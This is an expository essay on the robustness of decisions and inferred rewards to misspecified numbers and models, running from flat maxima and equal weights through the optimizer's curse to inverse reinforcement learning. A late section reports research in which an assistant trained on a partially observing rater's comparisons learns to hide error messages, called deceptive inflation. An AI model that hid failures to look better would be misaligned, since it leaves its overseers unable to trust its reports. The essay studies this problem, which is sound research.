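Treating or not treating one patient is not a choice along a smooth scale, and the loss for that patient grows in simple proportion to the distance from the threshold. The square comes back if a doctor applies a wrong threshold t′ to many patients, because a larger error affects more patients and also costs each of them more on average. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average loss is

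½ (B + C)(t′ − t)²

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards analyzed a task in which a right answer earns one cent, a wrong one earns nothing, and the best cutoff is 50%. Any cutoff between 25% and 75% loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings. This loss is larger than it sounds, because flipping a coin already earns two thirds of the maximum. Looking at the evidence can add only the remaining third, and the 8% is up to about a quarter of that.

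The flatness also depends on how patients' probabilities are distributed. With B at 99 and C at 1, a doctor who uses a cutoff of 5% instead of 1% loses an average of 0.08 per patient if all probabilities are equally common, which is trivial compared with the 49 per patient that treatment can gain. But in a screening program, everyone's probability might lie between 0 and 5%. The same doctor would then treat nobody, and the patients would lose the program's entire benefit, an average of 1.6 each if their probabilities are spread evenly over that range. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards expected uneven distributions mostly to make the maximum flatter, but this one makes it less flat.

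In their follow-up to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson concluded that the network also has a flat maximum. They scored its diagnoses with a quadratic rule that gives a perfect diagnosis a score of 1. The score was 0.883 with the expert's numbers and 0.881 with noise of 0.1 in natural log-odds, but it fell to 0.826 with noise of 0.25.

### Are decisions at least as robust as diagnoses?

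Henrion and colleagues' claim that decisions are at least as robust as diagnoses fails if their measure of diagnosis does not reflect the damage from errors. That measure, the average probability given to the truth, can even improve while the decisions get worse.

For example, for the patients with a 3% chance of a deadly disease, a network that correctly outputs 3% scores 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942. A network that outputs 0.5% scores 0.965, because most of the patients are healthy and it assigns a higher probability to that outcome. The second network is better by this measure, but every patient loses the whole benefit of treatment when it is used.

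The harm from noise also depends on the threshold. The noisy system, which reports 100% or 40% when the truth is 70%, does no harm if the threshold is below 40%, but if the threshold is above 70%, half the patients get a treatment they shouldn't. Averaged over all possible thresholds, with B + C held fixed, the loss from reporting q instead of p is ½(q − p)²(B + C). A measure of diagnosis meant to reflect decisions across many different stakes should therefore use the squared error.

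The amount of evidence also matters. With only the symptoms patients would volunteer, the three-disease network gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.22. With all the findings, including biopsies, the average over the three networks was 0.978. Noise seldom moves a probability that close to 0 or 1 across a threshold near 50%. But a doctor who should treat at a 1% risk needs the network to distinguish 0.5% from 3%, even though both are close to 0.

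### Equal and random weights

Many decisions depend on weights as well as probabilities. A common method scores each option by multiplying its attributes by weights and adding the results. The best-known evidence that rough weights are good enough is in Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which reports five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. In each, people or formulas predicted an outcome from several measured variables. For the random formulas, Dawes and Corrigan put the variables on a common scale, gave each weight the right sign, and drew its size at random, 10,000 times per comparison. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

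| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – |

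Random weights did at least as well as the judges every time, and equal weights did better still. For the students, equal weights even beat weights that regression had fitted to data, because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights. The psychiatric comparison is an exception that gets less attention. With 861 patients and 11 variables, fitted weights explained 21% of the variation in diagnoses, while equal weights explained 12%.

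Dawes attributes the general result to a flat maximum. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. He thinks experts are valuable mainly because they can choose the variables and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In a study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict it.

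This fits the view that people are better at structure than at numbers. It does not show how much harm structural errors do, because all the formulas in each comparison used the same variables with the correct signs.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much explained variance is lost when weights are wrong. For uncorrelated variables on a standard scale, the share of variance a formula leaves unexplained rises by the square of the error in each weight. Using 0.8 when the right weight is 0.9 loses 1% of the variance. If the right weights could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 and a forecaster uses 0.5 for all k of them, Wainer puts the expected loss at k/96. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared error over that range is 1/48. For two variables, the expected loss is about 4% of the variance instead of 2%, which is still modest.

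### Attributes that trade off

In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) accepted these results but denied that they apply to most decisions. A forecaster wants good predictions for every case, whereas a decision maker wants to find the best option. Options that are worse than another in every respect are easy to reject with any weights. Among the remaining options, being better on one attribute means being worse on another, so the attributes are negatively correlated.

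The correlation between attributes greatly affects how much harm wrong weights do. Suppose the true weights of two attributes are 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes are uncorrelated, scores based on equal weights have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores, so they explain about 80% of the variance. If the attributes have a correlation of −0.93, which McClelland considers typical of a moderate trade-off, equal weights explain only about 12%.

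He then measured the utility lost. In his example of a moderate trade-off, the available options lie on a quarter circle, x² + y² = 1, so someone can have all of one attribute and none of the other, or about 0.71 of both. When the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, different mistakes have the following results.

| Weights used | Option chosen | Share of the best possible utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 (correct) | (0.95, 0.32) | 100% |
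| 1 and 0 (second attribute left out) | (1, 0) | 95% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | 89% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (reversed) | (0.32, 0.95) | 60% |
| 0 and 1 (first attribute left out) | (0, 1) | 32% |

The flat maximum is still there. Reversing the weights is twice as large an error as making them equal, and it does nearly four times as much harm. But leaving out an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the harm depends on which attribute is missing. Leaving out the minor attribute does less harm than weighting the two equally, while leaving out the major one is the worst error in the table, worse even than reversing the weights.

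The sharper the trade-off, the more the weights matter. Equal weights never lose more than about 8% of the best possible utility when the trade-off is very mild. When it is sharp, they lose 11% even if the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and as much as 47% in the worst case. A fixed budget is the extreme case. If the value of a school subject grows in proportion to the money spent on it, and the weights are equal, every way of dividing the budget gets the same score, so the formula can't help choose between them.

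Two real cases show how much can depend on the weights. The Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 attributes of cars. Among 24 cars, equal weights picked one that scored 59 on the club's own weights, when the best car scored 68. The other case is the choice of handgun ammunition for the Denver police. Policymakers could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the injuries it causes, so the analysts weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and injured them less. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. McClelland uses the same case against them, pointing out that only three of the 80 bullets could be the best under any set of weights, and that the choice among those three depended heavily on the weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, choosing by equal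 weights would give up 35% of the possible utility.

Dawes and McClelland are both right about this case, since a bullet can be better than the old one without being the best. Dawes also reports that the analysts used three criteria, and that two of them, serious injury and harm to bystanders, were almost perfectly correlated. Equal weights therefore gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single criterion, so the choice of criteria had already partly determined the weights.

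Dawes has a reasonable defense of correlations for problems like student admissions, where the task is to pick the best applicant from a pool. If the scores follow a bell curve and a formula's correlation with true quality is 0.8, the top-scoring applicant gives on average 80% of the gain of a perfect choice, however large the pool. McClelland's warning applies more to options that somebody designs under a constraint, such as budgets, or to a search that has already eliminated the clearly worse options.

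Ranking the attributes may be enough to avoid most of the harm. McClelland found small losses when the weights were in the right order, and for the cars, weights based only on rank picked the same car as the club's own weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* tested three formulas for turning a ranking into weights and found them all "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best option. More detailed judgments can still help, even when they contain random error. In the simulations in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, weights based on judged ratios sometimes led to better decisions than weights based on rankings.

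### Missing attributes and wrong signs

For options without trade-offs, a simple calculation compares the different mistakes. Suppose ten uncorrelated attributes are equally important and vary equally.

| Mistake | Correlation with the true score |
|---|---|
| One attribute missing | 0.95 |
| Three attributes missing | 0.84 |
| Random weights, all with the right sign | about 0.82 |
| One attribute with the wrong sign | 0.80 |

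Making up all ten weights is about as bad as leaving out three attributes. Giving one attribute's weight the wrong sign is slightly worse than either, and much worse than leaving that attribute out. Positive correlations between attributes would make omissions less harmful, because the remaining attributes would carry some of the missing one's information.

Random weights therefore work well only if their signs are right. A sign is formally part of a number, but Dawes treats it as qualitative knowledge that experts supply along with the list of variables. Wainer goes further and says that forecasters should not use a variable if they don't know whether it predicts a higher or lower outcome. If signs count as structure, the numbers hardly matter in these models, but if signs count as part of the numbers, a single bad number can do serious damage.

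### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. It affects any choice based on noisy estimates, even if each estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

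In the simplest case, all the options are worth 0 and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the chosen option is then too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand. The decision maker will be disappointed but has lost nothing, since the other options were no better.

Choosing the wrong option causes a real loss only if the options differ in value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Each wrong choice loses at least 1 in value, so the average loss is at least 0.27. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, the decision maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the optimizer's curse almost disappears.

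Widening the search does the most damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose half the options are familiar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in their errors, and half are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 2. True values in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With five options in each group, the best-looking familiar option has an average estimate of 1.3 and an average true value of 1.0, while the best-looking unfamiliar one averages 2.6 and 0.5. With 500 in each group, the estimates rise to 3.4 and 6.8, and the true values to 2.7 and 1.4. The unfamiliar option now has the higher estimate almost every time, although it is worth half as much on average. The wider search still finds a better option than the narrower one did, but the loss from choosing between the groups by raw estimates grows from 0.5 to 1.4. If the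 errors grow fast enough as the search widens, the result is over-optimization.

Errors in weights behave differently because every option is scored with the same weights. Smith and Winkler note that the disappointment shrinks if the errors in different estimates are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average error is zero. If they are always opposite, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 1 every time.

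A wrong weight on an attribute that all the options share equally is therefore harmless. When attributes trade off, a wrong weight overrates the options that are strong on one attribute and underrates those that are strong on the other. If the attributes stay within a fixed range, there is a limit to the resulting loss, unlike the loss from independent errors in the estimates. On McClelland's quarter circle, for example, reversing the weights loses 40% of the utility however many options there are.

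Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' theorem to combine each estimate with a prior estimate, which removes the curse if the assumed distributions are correct. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar options, the familiar estimates are multiplied by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 0.2. An unfamiliar option estimated at 4 then counts as 0.8, and a familiar one estimated at 3 counts as 2.4.

Ben-Haim asks where those distributions are supposed to come from. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical Bayesian analysis gives a partial answer. It can estimate the spread of true values from the whole set of options, but it still requires a figure for how noisy the estimates are. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician reports publishing a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler did.

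Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior distributions. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can withstand the largest error and still reach that minimum, with error measured in units of each estimate's typical error. If the minimum is 1, the familiar option with an estimate of 3 can withstand an error of (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4 units, and the unfamiliar one with an estimate of 4 can withstand only (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. This method also picks the familiar option, but it requires knowing that the unfamiliar estimates are four times as noisy.

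## Theory of inferring rewards with a wrong model of the person

Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse works only if the decision maker knows how noisy the estimates are. A system that learns what people want by watching what they do has a similar problem, because it needs a model of their behavior and every model in common use is wrong to some extent. Theoretical results show that even an arbitrarily small error in one parameter of the model can reverse the inferred preferences, although an error of any size in another can be harmless.

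### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which gives points for each step, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a person's behavior and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents something to aim for. A reward function is often much shorter to describe than a policy, and it can guide a system in situations where nobody has watched the person act.

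A false reward function that produces the right behavior does no harm to developers who only want a system that imitates an expert. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the expert values, which is the use Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind.

The learner usually has to assume a discount rate γ, which means that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each result of each action. It also needs a behavioral model, usually one of these:

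- Optimality: the person always takes one of the best actions.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total discounted reward the person can expect after that action if all their later actions are optimal. The temperature parameter β sets how reliably they choose the better action.
- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight α on the bonus.

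For a single choice between two options, the last two models both reduce to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward multiplied by β or divided by α. They differ when decisions involve several steps, because a Boltzmann-rational person plans as if they will make no mistakes later.

### What more data can and cannot fix

Suppose a shopper prefers apples to cookies and takes an apple 90% of the time when she notices both. The apples are at the back of the shop, so she notices them on only one visit in five. She therefore takes an apple on 18% of her visits and a cookie on 82%. A learner that assumes she always sees both, with β = 1, estimates that she values cookies more than apples by ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. She actually values apples more, by 2.2. Additional visits shrink the learner's margin of error from about 0.5 in either direction after 100 visits to about 0.05 after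 10,000, but the estimate stays near 1.5 in favor of cookies.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens in general. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable, which means maximizing the average of log f(x|θ). If the data really come from some other distribution g, this average approaches

E[log f(x|θ)] = E[log g(x)] − D(g‖f_θ)

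where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term on the right is the same for every θ, so the estimate settles on whichever member of the wrong family is closest to the truth. White showed that this limit may or may not be right about the quantity of interest. He also derived tests for detecting that a model is wrong, but they depend on some visible misfit. The model of the shopper fits her choices perfectly.

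When a Bayesian learner's model is right, its posterior distribution settles on the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner has odds of about 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of one of the two wrong answers. Which one it favors can change as the tosses continue. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model that are closest to the true one.

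The closest fit also depends on which questions people answered. In the earlier example of three groups of labelers whose pooled preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), a Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C equal scores only if all three pairs are equally common in the data. If comparisons of A with B and of B with C are each ten times as common as comparisons of A with C, the best fit scores A well above C and predicts that 74% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

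*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the same dependence in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model usually can't represent the true reward exactly, so training finds the closest reward the model can represent, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The trained model can reverse people's preferences, or even score lower on the true reward than it did before training.

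### When two reward functions are close

To determine how much harm a wrong behavioral model does, we need a measure of how far the inferred reward is from the true one. Comparing their numerical values can be very misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but does not change which policy is best. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are almost equal, but they lead to opposite behavior.

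Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The ranking stays the same under three kinds of change:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state

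Potential shaping gives the person extra reward for reaching a state and, when they leave it, subtracts that amount divided by the discount factor, so the two cancel after discounting.

Skalse and Abate's distance removes all three kinds of difference before comparing the rewards. It is 0 if two reward functions rank the policies identically and 1 if the rankings are opposite. For a single choice among three options, the distance is calculated by subtracting the average from each set of rewards, scaling both sets to length 1, and halving the distance between them. Rewards of (3, 2, 1) are at distance 0 from (30, 20, 10), 1 from (1, 2, 3), and 0.5 from (2, 3, 1), which swaps the top two options.

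A small distance also guarantees that regret, the reward lost by following the wrong function, is a small share of the most that could be lost. A large distance means that some policy change that looks like an improvement would do real damage. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.5 is a large error, but smaller than their description suggests.

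### Wrong temperatures, discount rates and transition models

A wrong temperature is harmless by this measure. Boltzmann-rational behavior depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same is true of α in the maximum causal entropy model. The error could still matter if a developer adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as another person's reward or a penalty for taking risks, because the scale of the inferred reward then affects the total.

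A wrong discount rate is a different matter. Suppose the learner assumes γ₁ and the correct rate is γ₂. At γ₁, behavior cannot reveal whether the reward contains a shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

At the correct rate, the part in brackets is harmless, but the remainder can do harm and can be as large as we like, because the behavior doesn't limit Φ.

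For example, suppose a person can walk straight home, which is worth 1 point, or take a detour worth nothing. She discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. She walks straight home, which fits the true reward. Under the learner's assumption, it fits equally well with a reward that adds 182 points for starting the detour and subtracts 200 on the next step, because 0.91 × 200 = 182 and the two cancel. At 0.90, the detour is worth 182 − 180 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for walking straight home. A system that adopted this reward and planned with her real discount factor would send her on the detour.

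Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, removes the guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Published estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so the discount rate a learner assumes is likely to be off by much more than 0.01.

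They prove the same result for the transition model. If a person thinks an action has a 50% chance of each of two results, rewards of +100 for one and −100 for the other add nothing to the action's value. A learner that puts the chances at 51% and 49% would calculate that the same rewards add 2 points.

Larger errors can do harm with less extreme rewards. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 point for any rightward step. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Under both, steps to the left have the opposite signs. Both functions make choosing "right" worth 1 point on average, so the person's behavior doesn't reveal which one they have. On dry ground, where every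 step goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

All of these are errors in numbers, and the structure of the behavioral model is correct in each case. Whether an error is in a parameter or in the structure therefore doesn't predict how much harm it does. A wrong number is dangerous here if it multiplies something that the person's behavior doesn't determine. Chan and Darwiche's theorem for Bayesian networks, which limits how far one wrong number can move an answer, has no counterpart in this setting. A Bayesian network calculates an answer from numbers it already has, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior, and that reward may contain large hidden terms.

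Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behavior, such as those that come from watching a person for a limited time. They call a behavioral model continuous if a slight change in reward changes the behavior only slightly. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, and no continuous model is robust to these errors. For example, a shopper who prefers apples to cookies by 0.02 takes apples 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers cookies by 0.02 takes apples 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

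A nearly indifferent shopper loses very little when she gets the wrong snack, so this sounds less alarming than the theorem. But the learner usually doesn't know the temperature, so it can't tell a careful person with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Requiring the reward function to have some minimum size doesn't help, because shaping terms can supply the size without affecting the ranking. A learner would have to exclude those terms and also know that the remaining preferences are neither extremely weak nor unlimited in strength.

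### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also found a bad worst case. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they could construct for any data set a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they liked, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data, which hardly changes the person's overall behavior but affects every observation the learner has. Real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly the actions that were observed.

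Their positive result requires the reward to be identifiable, so that enough data from a correct model would single out one set of reward parameters θ. It also requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Under these conditions,

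average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and c measures how strongly the log-concavity holds. Improving the behavioral model therefore lowers the ceiling on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues also show that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate reach a seemingly contradictory result from different assumptions. If the data determine the reward parameters, the reward cannot contain a hidden shaping term. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not meet this condition, that log-concavity is hard to check, and that a small error in the parameters can still cause a large error in the ranking of policies.

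The guarantee can also be too weak to use. For the discount rate, the limit on D is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, this comes to about 11. A divergence that large would allow the model to assign a probability of about 1 in 60,000 to what the person actually does. The error grows in proportion, but the multiplier is very large when people look far ahead.

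Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or go past lava to a goal worth more. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping or undervalued future rewards. The learner's error rose steadily with the size of the bias, without sudden jumps. The same held for a simulated person who had to land a spacecraft and misjudged its engines or was still learning the controls.

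Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the group and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot. The learner inferred where the people were trying to land more accurately as the mixture came closer to the human policy.

In each of these tasks, the only unknown was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A learner that already knows everything else about the reward can't infer a loan of 200 points, so the worst results could not occur in these experiments. They still show that restricting the set of possible rewards can work. Skalse and Abate accept this, and add that if the true reward probably belongs to some limited set, such as simple reward functions, a guarantee for that set holds with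 the same probability. In the example of the walk home, a learner that preferred small rewards would never choose 182 and −200. But the restriction might exclude what the person really wants, which would be a structural error.

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model is safe exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind, which covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It proves that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own mistaken reward does. It also confirms that a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, within limits on the reward's size.

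Many human biases change behavior in ways that a small change in reward would not. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them. In the paper's simulations, assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and learners that were given the type of bias sometimes inferred more from irrational people than from rational ones.

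### Options the person never considered

The shopper who overlooks apples has a different choice set from the one the learner assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a man who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that thinks he also saw a cheaper, larger bag infers that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

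They tested such errors in four grid worlds where a simulated human demonstrates a route to a goal past lava. The table gives the robot's average regret relative to a robot that knows the human's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

| Robot's assumed options | Best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the human's | Open to both | 0.04 |
| All of the human's and more | Open to both | −0.04 |
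| Partly the same as the human's | Open to both | −0.001 |
| All of the human's and more | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Partly the same as the human's | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

Most errors had no effect, and the median regret was zero in every row. But in the last row, one error caused a loss of 24.7 points. In that row, the human might have only two poor routes and choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list of the human's options also includes several shorter and safer routes, the human seems to have picked the worst one, so the robot concludes that the human wants to walk as far as possible through lava.

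Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows cancel. If the human would make the same choice from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This structural error therefore behaves like random error. Real oversights probably don't cancel as well, because people routinely miss options that a robot would list, and the reverse is rarer.

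Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err toward assuming too many options, which makes the last row less likely, but their experiment with a more realistic bias shows that this is not always safe. They simulated a human who considered only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The robot's list had one extra route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and including it led to a regret of 0.666. The robot in the peanut example also assumes too many options.

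### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from biases

A natural response to all this is to let the system learn the behavioral model along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this fails without further assumptions, even if the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behavior a planner. Any behavior is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. If a shopper always buys cookies, for instance, all of these explanations fit:

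| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best of what she notices, but overlooks apples | Apples |
| Takes whatever she likes best | Exactly what she does |
| Ignores her own preferences | Nothing in particular |
| Takes whatever she likes least | The opposite of what she does |

A system that can't rule out any of these can't guarantee low regret. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

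Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the person's behavior, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behavior. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a few lines to such a description, while a realistic account has to add details about each bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Preferring simplicity therefore leads to the absurd explanations. It also can't separate a realistic account from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans against those wants, because reversing both takes hardly any extra code.

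Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language. But the mirror image alone is enough to cause trouble, even if the conjecture is false. Watching the person in more situations doesn't remove the mirror image, whereas observations in suitably different environments can reduce hidden shaping terms.

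People regularly judge one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine needs some of these too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries to supply them through examples, using cases where the rewards are already known to learn how to predict rewards from behavior. This avoids writing down a behavioral model, but somebody has to provide the known rewards, and the people in the examples have to make the same kinds of mistakes as the people the system will serve.

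*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do. It points out that earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations, which removes some of the ambiguity. If a rater sees everything that happened and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to an added constant, which is sufficient to find the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the rater sees only part of what happened.

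One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are illustrative. An attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth -4, a failure with a hidden message is worth -5, and not trying is worth 0. An attempt is therefore worth 0.5 points on average if the assistant leaves errors visible, and 0 if it hides them.

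The rater sees only a log. If the log shows nothing, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she values that result at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 points, and training on her comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. More comparisons would not help. She would rate the honest attempt higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

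Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underrated, for instance by printing long logs the rater would rather not read. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the rater, then any policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

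A developer who knew exactly what the rater believes could correct for some of this. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. Even with a perfect model of the rater, a learner could still give a very high value to successes where the assistant had arranged to hide errors, and so teach it to hide them.

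When the comparisons leave no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred reward. The multiplier can be large if the comparisons barely rule out that ambiguity. Like Hong and colleagues' result, the guarantee requires the reward to be identifiable when the model is right.

They tested the correction on four cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and training with the correct beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the comparisons would leave the reward ambiguous. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors.

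## Experiments that corrupt preference labels

Labelers who see everything that happened still misread answers, guess, or click the wrong button. To measure how much harm these mistakes do, researchers take comparisons they treat as correct, corrupt some of them, train a language model on the result, and grade its answers. Random mistakes do fairly little harm until they are very common, but mistakes that follow a pattern can do much more. The usual check on a reward model often fails to detect the damage.

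### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fraction ε of the labels flips at random. The share of labels that favor A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

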